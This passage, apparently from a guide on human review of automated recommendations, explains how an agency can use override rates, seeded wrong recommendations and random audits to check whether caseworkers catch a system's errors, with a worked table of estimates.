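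For the benefit claim, the best combination to test first is probably showing contrary passages on every screen and asking the single question before every recommended refusal. This targets the most likely serious error, overlooking evidence in a long file, without requiring caseworkers to do all the work twice.

### Checking reviewers after launch

Good results in a trial may not last, because caseworkers get used to the system, workloads grow, and confidence scores can drift. The agency therefore needs to check live decisions as well.

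The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. A low rate by itself doesn't show that the system or its reviewers are performing well. In the first example of reliance, caseworkers B and C both overrode 12 percent of recommendations, but only B improved on the system. In the worked example, explanations cut the override rate from 21.5 to 10 percent. A manager might conclude that the system had improved, but caseworkers were catching fewer errors.

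The override rate becomes informative when the agency also knows the error rate. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and caseworkers override only 30, they have accepted at least 70 wrong recommendations. Unusual patterns are also worth investigating, such as a sudden fall in the override rate after an update or a caseworker who never overrides anything.

An agency can measure over-reliance directly by placing deliberately wrong recommendations in the normal queue, as in AESIA's forced error mode. These seeded errors should copy real ones from audits and appeals, because obvious errors would overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. If a team catches 35 of 50, its catch rate is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The agency should tell staff that it seeds errors, but not which files contain them. It should use the results mainly to improve screens and workloads,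 since caseworkers who fear punishment may reject good recommendations to be safe.

Later outcomes show what happened in only some real cases. Claimants seldom appeal against benefits they should not have received, and some who were wrongly refused never appeal. The bank sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted, so it can check the loans that officers approved despite a high risk score. If the model predicted that 18 percent of these borrowers would default and only 9 percent do, the officers probably know something relevant that the model doesn't account for.

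A random audit fills much of this gap. Senior caseworkers decide a sample of finished claims afresh, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Suppose caseworkers accepted 950 of 1,000 recommendations and overrode 50. The seniors check 100 of the accepted ones and find 6 wrong, which suggests about 57 in all. They also check every override and find that 30 were right:

| | Estimate |
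|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 57 + 30 = 87 |
| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | 57 of 87, or 66% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 20 of 913, or 2% |
| Accuracy of the system alone | 91.3% |
| Accuracy after review | 92.3% |

On these figures, the caseworkers improve on the system by one percentage point and miss two-thirds of its errors. The estimate of 57 errors is rough, because finding 6 in a sample of 100 is consistent with a total of about 27 to 118. The agency should combine several months of audits before drawing a firm conclusion.

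The agency can then test a change on live claims, for example by hiding the trace summary from a random half of caseworkers for three months and comparing audit results. If reviewers still miss most errors after such changes, the agency can't count their approval as a safeguard. It should give them fewer files, or use the system only to find evidence, not to make recommendations.
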